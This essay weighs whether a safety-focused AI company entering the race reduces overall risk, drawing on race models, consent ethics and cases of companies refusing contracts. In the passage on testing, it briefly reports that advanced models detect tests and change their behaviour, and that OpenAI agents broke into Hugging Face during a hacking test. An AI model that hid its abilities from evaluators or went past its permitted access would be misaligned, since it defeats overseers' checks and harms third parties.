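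A company also cannot choose its chance of winning and the danger of its system independently. Spending more on speed can improve its chance of winning, but is likely to make its own system more dangerous and its rivals more anxious. If it tests for another six months to make the system safer, a rival may finish first. A founder who promises a 25 per cent chance of winning and a system half as dangerous as anyone else's has to explain how the company will achieve both.

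The model also leaves out the benefits of AI arriving sooner and what the founders might have achieved with the same talent outside the industry. It includes only the total risk, so it can't be used to decide whether the company may impose its share of that risk on other people.

### Why teams in a race cut back on safety

The size of the speed-up depends on how competitors react to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone,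 including the winner.

How much a team will risk depends partly on how much it minds a rival winning, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team gets a value of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

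Consider a team that knows nobody's skill, including its own. If it cuts its safety a little, it becomes more likely to win, which it values more highly when its enmity is greater. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. The model is in equilibrium when these two effects balance for every team, so that none can do better by changing its safety level alone. The probability of disaster is then:

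1 − *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is at least *e* × *n*, all teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

Suppose that *μ* is 1, so that a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. Suppose also that enmity is at its maximum of 1. A single team has no reason to skip precautions, so the risk is zero. With two teams the risk is 50 per cent, with three 67 per cent, and with five 80 per cent. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. Raising *μ* also lowers the risk, because a team gains less by dropping precautions when the race depends mostly on skill.

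The risk also depends on what teams know about one another, and it is always lowest when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With two teams, maximum enmity and *μ* set at 2, the risk in that case is zero. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill, because a weak team that happens to win will have taken large risks. If everyone's skill is public, it is 42 per cent, because the leader sets its precautions according to its lead and drops most of them when the second team is close behind. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

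Extra teams don't always increase the danger either. When each team knows only its own skill, only the weaker ones cut corners. If skill matters a lot, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team will win. With *μ*, the importance of skill, at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues still think dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and they generally favour encouraging teams to merge, whereas a careful newcomer adds a team.

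None of these percentages is a forecast for AI. The teams in the model have no customers, regulators or reputations, and they all follow the same strategy, so none is more conscientious than the others. The model therefore covers the harm an ordinary extra competitor might do, and a careful newcomer could do less. A founder's reasons for distrusting rivals may also matter. Enmity in the model is how bad it would be if a rival's AI worked, so a founder who just thinks rivals are sloppy doesn't have high enmity. But a founder who thinks a rival would use a working AI to seize power does, and in the model this is a reason to take more risks oneself.

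*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that a newcomer could speed up the field even if it took all its staff and chips from its rivals. In the paper's model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts part of the pool from safety to speed, which increases both the total speed and the danger of the AGI that results.

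Their model also has a critical market size, above which companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Below it, they can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Joining a race is therefore weak evidence that a company thinks the race is worth winning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public developer can improve matters in some environments, as can mergers or ways of committing companies to safety. This gives some support to the idea that a careful entrant can help, but a private company can't assume that the result applies to it, because a public developer doesn't have to please investors.

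### When companies cooperate on safety

Companies can escape this trap if each has enough reason to be careful when the others are. Askell and colleagues count a company as cooperating if it keeps spending an acceptable amount on responsible development, so it can still compete in every other way. They compare the company's expected gains from cooperating and from cutting back, given how likely it thinks the other side is to cooperate.

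Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns nothing and the careless one earns 12. Each earns more by being careless whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both were careful than if both were careless. Suppose a regulator then fines carelessness by 3. A careless company now earns 9 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, so being careful earns more on average if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. With a fine of 5, being careful earns more whatever the rival does.

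The fine makes carelessness less attractive whatever the other company does. Askell and colleagues say companies are also more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, or lose less from being careful alone. They add that companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate than companies that meet once, because they can build trust and retaliate against cheating.

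A newcomer can damage these conditions just by being good at its work. When the leading companies are close together, each has more to gain from cutting corners while the others hold back, and more reason to fear that the others will cut them. Each additional company is also one more that the rest have to trust. If a company will be careful only when all its rivals are, and each rival is independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, the chance that all of them are careful is 81 per cent with two rivals and 59 per cent with five.

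However, a newcomer can make cooperation easier. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on safety, more outside oversight, stronger incentives to meet safety standards, and correcting exaggerated beliefs about how much companies' interests conflict. A company that is open about its intentions and conduct gives others grounds to trust it, and trust on one side tends to increase trust on the other. In the race model, the danger can increase when teams learn how skilled their rivals are, but a company can prove that it tests its systems properly without revealing how far ahead it is.

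Good intentions may not be enough without enforcement. Observers generally consider the nuclear power industry's voluntary safety scheme more successful than the chemical industry's. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful penalties.

### An experiment with pairs of players

Real people don't always behave like the teams in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people online to play a simplified technology race, and analysed the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and usually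 paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they tied.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. In the 90 per cent version, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against someone who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with only about a 10 per cent chance of a setback in a race of nine rounds.

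People chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 than at 60, but they found no meaningful difference. They had also expected a player's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. They added the 10 per cent version after collecting the first data. It differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect that was only just statistically significant.

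The results that bear on races come from analyses the researchers had not planned. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, as one would expect if carelessness spreads between competitors. But when the researchers allowed for the possibility that some pairs were more reckless than others, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in a comparable regression without that allowance, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

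The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.113 without that control). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction, and those in the lead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. It would be unwise to conclude from these results that falling behind makes companies reckless.

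The experiment also can't measure the effect of a newcomer, because Fernández Domingos and Han had every player face exactly one opponent. Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, whereas AI companies could also harm people outside the race. Players took the riskier option more than half the time even though they could lose their own winnings. They might be less careful with other people's safety, although some people are more careful when somebody else could get hurt.

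### Two readings of the AI case

Some critics accept that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still think it makes the outcome worse. They believe its strong models force other companies to hurry and its success attracts money and talent to the field. In the break-even model, they think this speed-up adds more risk than the company's modest chance of winning can offset. Amodei's concession that a company in the lead speeds up the field supports part of this view, though it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

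Competition between countries could add to the speed-up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that trying to reach AGI first could set off a race to the bottom on safety. They write about the United States and China, not companies, and don't think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a company that justifies its speed by pointing to China may help create the competitor it fears. It would also overstate the risk of staying out, because part of that risk comes from a race that has not fully begun.

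Defenders of Anthropic argue that other companies already had large budgets and strong reasons to hurry, so one more may have brought powerful AI forward by only a few months. In return, they say, the world gets the research and influence that Anthropic says its commercial success makes possible. They think a company that lagged behind its rivals would have little influence, because those rivals could ignore its example and legislators would have no special reason to listen to it. Lowering the risk from rivals by even a few percentage points could matter more than Anthropic's own chance of winning, provided that rivals copy its good practices.

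This defence has its own difficulty. The better the company's models are, the more attention its safety practices receive, but the harder its rivals have to work to keep up. Staying slightly behind the leader may not solve this. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when skill is public, the leader's caution depends on its distance from second place, so a company just behind it applies about as much pressure as a rival can. The founders could have avoided this by setting up an organisation that tests other companies' models without building its own, but it would have needed those companies' cooperation or a law requiring them to give it access.

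The balance can also change as more teams enter. In the version of the race model where nobody knows anyone's skill, with *μ* and enmity both at 1, the third team to enter adds about 17 points to the risk, but the sixth adds only about 3. An early entrant may therefore have added a lot of risk by joining, but be able to remove very little by leaving once many others have joined. Where skill is public, the company's position matters more than the number of teams. The leader can be more careful if a close second drops out, but has no reason to change its behaviour if the last-place team does.

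## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

A careful newcomer could pass the break-even test and still wrong the people it endangers. On the forum commenter's figures, assuming no speed-up and no influence on rivals, a company with a 25 per cent chance of building the decisive system lowers the total risk from 30 per cent to 26.25 per cent, but 3.75 points of that remaining risk would come from its own system. People could welcome the lower total and still object to those 3.75 points, because they never gave a private company permission to risk their lives.

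Expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, does not account for whether the people exposed agreed to the risk. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that this calculation treats risks as impersonal, whereas most people care who exposes whom to a danger. A climber who accepts a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal fall wrongs nobody, but he would wrong a stranger if he exposed her to the same chance without her consent.

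### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that is beginning to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. Altman also wanted to do something useful, and in Häggström's view he also risked a harm many orders of magnitude larger than the benefit.

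Häggström acknowledges three differences between the taxi driver and Altman, and thinks each gives Altman a stronger obligation to hold back. The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, since GPT-5 could help many millions of customers, but a model that escaped human control could kill eight billion people. Unlike Altman, the driver asks the people at risk whether they agree to it.

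Häggström is clearly right that the driver should ask the passengers. The lack of a reliable estimate also counts against Altman if, as Häggström believes, the developer has to prove that the risk is small. The difference in stakes is more debatable, because the benefits of AI are larger too. If one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge, a 1 per cent risk may be worth taking, although the driver should still ask the others. People who expect AI to cure diseases or prevent other disasters see its development in much the same way.

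No such catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but that doesn't show the decision to release it was right. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before an exceptionally heavy load crosses it, despite a 50 per cent risk of collapse. According to a view called actualism, the engineer acted rightly if the bridge happens to hold. But nobody can know whether it will hold until the load has crossed, so actualism doesn't help the engineer decide what to do.

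Governments have also taken such gambles. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their report still called further work highly desirable. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but as Häggström says, the people in charge did not know that.

He concludes that it is morally impermissible for the leading companies to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't one day kill everyone, and he argues that their safety tests can't provide such guarantees. Testers can try only a limited number of situations, and users have kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release. A sufficiently clever model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced systems can often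 detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

Testing a model can itself put people in danger, because a company has to run the model to test it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them.

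### How much risk a person would accept

Häggström doesn't demand perfect safety, which nobody can guarantee. He wouldn't object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of catastrophe. He is less comfortable with one in a million, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths from a single product if eight billion people are at risk. He doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. A 2 per cent probability is not tiny, however, and it amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

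That percentage comes from *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name refers to the scholar of legend who trades his soul for knowledge. Aaronson wrote that his own parameter might be as high as 2 per cent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction that a person would accept before calling for a halt to AI development.

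Aaronson gave his forecast in a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, though some readers took the earlier 2 per cent as his forecast. He put the chance that the race to build AI would play a central role in human extinction at about 2 per cent too, and the chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity at about the same or higher. He therefore favoured continuing, with "extreme caution". He also thought humanity was already in serious danger from nuclear war, climate change and other threats before AI came along.

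If he is right, stopping AI would also leave people facing dangers they never agreed to. A society deciding whether to ban the technology should take that seriously. It is a weaker excuse for a company, because one company's decision not to build AI does not expose anyone to nuclear war.

Other people may accept much less risk than Aaronson. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes a calculation by economists in which the acceptable risk of extinction from AI is below one in 100,000, if people dislike risk as much as research suggests. That is less than a two-thousandth of Aaronson's figure. The result depends on how the economists model the dislike of risk, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that everybody shares one person's Faust parameter.

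Häggström warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If each new model carries an independent 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe after *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 82 per cent after ten releases and first falls below 50 per cent after 35. Five companies that each released two models a year would reach 35 releases in three and a half years. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 per cent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent.

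Aaronson didn't make this mistake, since his bargain covers everything humanity would learn. The arithmetic also assumes the risks are independent. If the main danger is that a training method used for every model is unsafe, the early releases provide some evidence about the later ones, and the total risk rises more slowly. But later models are more capable, so a good record with weaker ones may not be very reassuring. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear weapons. They think deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run, yet governments behave as if it will work forever because it has worked so far.

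The heads of AI companies have not claimed that the risk is negligible. According to Häggström, Amodei put it at 10 to 25 per cent in a 2023 interview. That year Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", though that phrase does not give a probability. In May 2023, both men and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI.

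These statements are from 2023, and the people who made them may have changed their minds as the technology advanced. Amodei's range was a personal judgement about AI as a whole. It can't be read as the risk of each release, because at 10 per cent per release humanity would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Even as a total, it is 5 to 12.5 times what Aaronson would accept, so a person who shared his Faust parameter and believed Amodei's estimate would have to turn down the bargain. A company whose chief executive has given such a range can hardly say that the danger is too small to need anyone's permission.

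### Why informed consent is the wrong model

A patient hears about the risks of an operation and can refuse it. Häggström at first finds it plausible that Altman should likewise need his informed consent, but then turns to a difficulty raised by Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who studies risk. If everyone affected by a large engineering project can veto it, no such project can go ahead. Without a veto, some people will face the risk against their will, and calling the arrangement informed consent is misleading because, as Hansson puts it, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

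AI is an extreme case because it could affect everyone on Earth. But the difficulty also arises on a smaller scale, since a veto would let a few residents block a factory that a whole country needs. A veto also gives people no say in what the company proposes. The gas company's neighbours, for instance, might prefer a better seal on the canisters to a ban on the gas.

Even if a company doesn't need each person's consent, there are limits on the risks it may impose. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from the principle that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others. Society has to override this right in some cases, but he thinks it may do so only when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. Driving is a plausible example, since each driver puts the others in a little danger and they all get to use the roads.

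Developing AI fits this principle less well. Ordinary people can't expose Altman to a comparable danger in return, and many of those at risk have never used his products. They might still benefit a great deal, for example from new medicines, but they have no guarantee of it.

It is also unclear how small a risk must be before the right no longer applies. *Risk Ethics* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick asking how small a probability of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them. Most people think it wrong to drive with a one in ten chance of hitting a pedestrian, and acceptable to drive with a one in a billion chance. Nobody has found a credible way to derive the probability at which it becomes wrong. For AI, the exact threshold hardly matters if the risk is anywhere near Amodei's range, but it would matter to a company that could show it added only a one in a million risk.

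### Other ways to get permission

Häggström thinks the companies need collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and the voters understand it. He says nothing of the kind exists. Such elections would give private companies the public mandate they lack, but American voters can't give American companies permission to endanger people in Nigeria. A majority might also accept the risk on behalf of a minority who would gain little from it.

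When people ask what right companies have to release AI, Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody did, and most of us are glad they went ahead. But the people who sold the first cars did not believe they had a substantial chance of killing everyone, and governments later made drivers get licences. Aaronson also asks what right anyone has to take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. An elected legislature could answer that question much more easily than OpenAI could justify its own authority.

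A regulator could instead decide for the public, as medicines regulators do before a company may sell a new drug. This is probably the most practical option, because a regulator can demand evidence, limit the risk and withdraw its approval later. A company does not have this approval merely because no law forbids what it is building. Approval would do less to justify the risk if the company had lobbied for weak rules, or if the regulator relied on tests with the faults Häggström describes.

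A company might claim that people would agree to the risk if they considered it fairly. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. *Risk Ethics* concludes that no imagined situation of this kind has made risks easier to judge. Aaronson might accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction to find out the true theory of quantum gravity, but people who don't care about quantum gravity probably wouldn't. A company that wants to go ahead also has an interest in imagining that everyone would agree.

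Compensation works better for limited harms than for extinction. The gas company can pay a neighbour it injures, but nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction, so an AI company would have to pay people in advance for exposing them to the risk. Even $1,000 for each of eight billion people would cost $8 trillion, and anyone who turned down the money would still not have agreed to the risk.

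### Preferring the careful company

Anthropic's defenders can reply that people will face the risk from its rivals anyway, and may prefer that a careful company take part. Suppose the taxi driver has decided to jump no matter what the passengers say. A more skilful driver is sitting beside him, and if she took the wheel, the chance of a fatal crash would fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Most passengers would want her to take over, even though she would then be the one risking their lives.

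The taxi comparison is too favorable to the company, because taking the wheel of a taxi stops the other driver, whereas OpenAI kept developing AI after Anthropic's founders left. But if Anthropic's entry does lower the total risk, the reply meets even a demanding standard. *Risk Ethics* contrasts two principles. The collectivist principle allows people to impose a risk if it brings a greater benefit to anyone, which can mean sacrificing a few people for the rest. The individualist principle allows it only if the person exposed to the risk gets the greater benefit. A company that reduces everyone's chance of dying satisfies both principles.

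Captain Responsible may kill villagers whom Captain Reckless would have missed, but extinction would kill everyone, so the people the careful company endangers are the same people it protects. The reply doesn't extend to smaller harms, such as lost jobs or a hacked business, where the victims may benefit little from the company's work. It also fails if the company has misjudged its effect on the race.

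Even where the reply succeeds, people can prefer one risk-taker to the others without authorising any of them. A hostage may prefer a gentle guard to a violent one without agreeing to captivity, and the taxi passengers would rather nobody jumped. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people, at least in the West, want to slow the race to superintelligence. Polls are weaker evidence than votes, since few respondents have had to think about what slowing down would require them to give up. But if the polls are roughly right, a company that treats being the public's second choice as permission to proceed is disregarding the public's preference for slowing down.

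Doctors sometimes operate on an unconscious patient without consent, because they can't ask the patient, who would probably say yes. An AI company can't justify imposing risk on the public this way, because it can ask. It can tell people how large it thinks the risk is, ask governments to decide whether anyone should build the technology, and accept a decision to stop the whole industry. Even if governments won't decide, the company has no right to decide for the public how much risk is acceptable. It may still have a good reason to develop the technology, though, and the people at risk have less to complain about if it has made them safer.

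## When a company refuses to build or sell

Companies in several industries have given up work that they or their critics considered harmful, so they can be compared with whoever replaced them. The useful facts in each case are what the company refused to do, who could take its place, how long that took, whether the replacement did more harm, and what the company lost by refusing.

### An oil stake in Sudan

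Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company, entered Sudan in 1998, during a civil war between the government in Khartoum and rebels in the south. It owned a quarter of the Greater Nile Oil Project, which produced about 250,000 barrels a day. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan*, human rights groups argued that the company's involvement supported the forced displacement of people from the oil areas and that the government used oil money to buy arms. In October 2002 Talisman announced it would sell its stake to ONGC Videsh, the overseas arm of India's state oil company, and completed the sale the following March.

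Talisman easily found a buyer for its stake in the Greater Nile oil project. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Talisman closes on sale of GNOP stake to ONGC unit* (2003) attributes the delay in closing to Talisman's partners, who had the right to buy the stake first. According to MEED's *Talisman completes Greater Nile sale*, the Chinese and Malaysian state companies threatened to use that right, and Khartoum did not want either of them to own more of the project. If ONGC had withdrawn, another buyer was probably ready. The sale also gave nobody a reason to stop pumping, since it transferred a share in a working oil field.

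Talisman received about $771 million, including interest, according to Al Bawaba's *Talisman completes sale of Sudan assets* (2003). In Energy News Bulletin's *Canadian oil giant exits African war zone*, its chief executive, Jim Buckee, called this a good deal for shareholders and said the controversy had distracted from the company's other assets. StrategyPage's *Sudan* (2003) concluded that Talisman was cutting its losses, because it had invested $750 million by mid-2000, but this leaves out the oil it had sold in the meantime. The buyer paid Talisman for the future income it gave up in Sudan.

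In the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Firm to Sell Stake in Sudan Over Criticism*, Buckee also argued that his company's presence had forced the government to show some restraint in the war, by bringing it into contact with a democratic perspective and the world economy. If he was right, the people living near the oil fields lost a little protection when Talisman left. ONGC was less exposed to pressure from human rights groups, and India's government was less likely than Canada's to complain to Khartoum. But Buckee had an interest in saying his company was a good influence, and a buyer that faces less criticism doesn't necessarily do more harm.

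Later events in Sudan don't show what effect the sale had. The government and the main southern rebels had already agreed on a framework for peace in July 2002, and they signed a full agreement in January 2005. Another war began in Darfur, in the west, in early 2003. It would be far-fetched to attribute either the peace or the new war to a change in who owned a quarter of one oil project. Measuring the sale's effect would require records of attacks and displacement around the fields before and after it, and similar records from fields whose owners stayed the same. The ownership record supports the more limited conclusion that Talisman's departure did not cut off the government's oil money.

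An earlier refusal might have mattered more. Chevron discovered oil in Sudan in the 1970s and suspended its work in 1984, after rebels killed three of its workers. Sudan did not export oil until 1999. Chevron stopped to protect its staff, and the war kept other companies away too, so its absence doesn't explain the whole delay. Still, an oil field without a pipeline is much easier to hold up than one that is already exporting. When Talisman arrived in 1998, the pipeline was unfinished, and Talisman's money and expertise were worth more to the Sudanese government than they were five years later. Even then, its Chinese and Malaysian partners might have finished the pipeline without it.

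### Drugs for executions

In 2010 most American states that executed prisoners used three drugs, starting with an anaesthetic called sodium thiopental. Hospira was its only American manufacturer. The company planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira said it couldn't give one, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop making thiopental. The decision also harmed patients, because hospitals lost an anaesthetic.

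States had already begun turning to pentobarbital, a sedative that the Danish company Lundbeck sold for treating epilepsy. Lundbeck objected to executions but at first said it could not control where its product went. In July 2011 it stopped supplying general wholesalers and began screening buyers through a single distributor, so that hospitals could still order the drug but prisons that carried out executions could not. Later that year it sold the product to another company, Akorn, on the condition that Akorn keep the restrictions. Talisman could not have solved its problem this way, because the harm its critics objected to was the money paid to Khartoum, which any owner of the stake would have paid.

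Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015 and announced similar controls on seven drugs in 2016, after more than 20 other drug companies had adopted their own restrictions. Executions in the United States fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016. The restrictions probably don't explain the whole decline, because executions had been falling since 1999 and juries were imposing fewer death sentences. Texas managed to get pentobarbital throughout the period, and its executions still fell from 13 to 7, or by 46 per cent, while those in the rest of the country fell from 30 to 13, or by 57 per cent. These numbers are small, but they suggest that much of the decline would have happened without the restrictions.

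The effect is clearer in individual states. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, and its officials said they could not obtain the drugs. During those 13 years some condemned prisoners won lesser sentences on appeal and others died of natural causes. In 2023 the state passed a law hiding its suppliers' identities, and it soon obtained pentobarbital. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine repeatedly postponed executions because he feared drug companies would stop selling medicines to other state agencies if prison officials diverted their products.

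Other states found replacements sooner. In 2013 Texas turned to a compounding pharmacy, a small business that mixes drugs to order without the approval a manufacturer needs. Several states passed secrecy laws like South Carolina's because pharmacies often stopped supplying them under public pressure. These laws also made it harder for prisoners and the public to find out about the quality of the drugs. Some states tried midazolam, a sedative that is poorly suited to keeping a person unconscious through severe pain. In 2014 Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma, partly because staff had placed his intravenous line badly, and Joseph Wood took almost two hours in Arizona.

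In 2024 Alabama killed Kenneth Smith by making him breathe pure nitrogen through a mask. Witnesses saw him shake and gasp for several minutes. Some industrial gas companies have refused to supply nitrogen for executions. But nitrogen makes up most of the air and factories buy it in bulk, so refusing to sell it achieves much less than refusing to sell a patented or closely regulated drug. In 2025 the number of executions nationwide rose above 40 again. Florida, which still used lethal injection, accounted for much of the increase.

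The drug companies' refusals postponed some executions, probably prevented a few, and may have made others more painful. That result might satisfy someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths, but not someone who cares mainly about suffering. Refusing cost the companies very little, because prisons bought tiny quantities. The refusals had this much effect partly because there were few drug makers and federal law restricted imports, which kept states from simply ordering thiopental from abroad. The European Union began controlling exports in December 2011, so a company there could no longer profit from being less scrupulous than Lundbeck.

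### Searching for a stranger's face

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that Google had built a tool for identifying people from photographs and decided not to release it, because he worried about how people would use it. Facebook later made an internal app that could identify its employees through a phone's camera, and it didn't release that either. Both companies used facial recognition to organise photos or suggest whom to tag, but they held back tools that would let people identify strangers.

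A small company called Clearview AI built it instead. Its founders, who started work in 2017, copied billions of photographs from Facebook and other websites and matched faces against them. When the *New York Times* revealed the company's existence in January 2020, Clearview claimed to have more than three billion images and said that over 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service in the previous year.

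Clearview was founded about six years after Schmidt's statement, but Google's restraint explains only part of that gap. In 2011 few organisations had both the photographs and the skill to build such a tool. Over the next few years, improvements in neural networks made face matching far more accurate, and researchers shared their methods. Google helped other people learn how to make the product it was withholding. Its researchers published one of the leading methods in 2015, and academics soon released free software based on it.

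Clearview was clearly worse than Google in one respect, because it collected photographs from websites without asking the people in them, and Facebook and other sites demanded that it stop. But it sold its service mainly to police, whereas Google could have given a face search to anyone with a phone, including stalkers. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private businesses and individuals in the United States. A less careful company with a few hundred customers can do less harm than a careful one with a billion. However, another replacement, the website PimEyes, lets the public search for faces, so the harm Google had wanted to avoid still occurred, on a smaller scale.

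In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM said that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said that it wasn't selling the technology to American police and promised not to until Congress regulated it. Police forces could still buy from specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia, and Clearview said that it would keep supplying them. Five years later, Congress had still not passed the law that Microsoft wanted.

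IBM, Amazon and Microsoft probably gave up little revenue by withdrawing, and police probably lost little. The decisions may have strengthened the public case against facial recognition, but that effect is hard to measure. In 2023 IBM took a contract to develop a biometrics platform with face matching for the British government, so it's unclear how much business it meant to refuse.

### Google and Project Maven

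Pressure from employees led to one of the best-known refusals in the technology industry. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would finish the contract but not renew it when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would be consistent with those principles.

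The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most important contractor, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which military staff use to organise intelligence and select targets. A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google may have delayed some of the early work, but it didn't stop the programme from becoming much larger and closer to the use of force than the version its employees had opposed.

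In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained the change by saying that global competition for AI leadership had increased and that democracies should lead. By August 2026 Google was an established military supplier. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that OpenAI's and xAI's chatbots were being added to a Pentagon service that already offered Google's.

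The employees' campaign still changed what Google did for almost seven years. While the pledge lasted, employees who didn't want to help build targeting systems got what they asked for, but people hit by drone strikes had less to gain from it. Defenders of the programme would add that better image analysis can help soldiers avoid killing the wrong people, in which case a delay would have done harm. There is too little public evidence about Maven's accuracy to say which effect was larger.

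### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic let the military use its models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) But Amodei refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans, which he considered incompatible with democratic values, or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help with research.

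Accounts of the negotiations differ. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's version from a court filing. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy, and in September it asked for permission to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, recalled in NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'* that the contract he read prohibited battlefield management and missile defence. Both accounts could be true if Michael was describing the contract before Anthropic gave up the other restrictions. He also objected to such limits in principle, arguing that a company that sells the military a plane doesn't get to say where to fly it.

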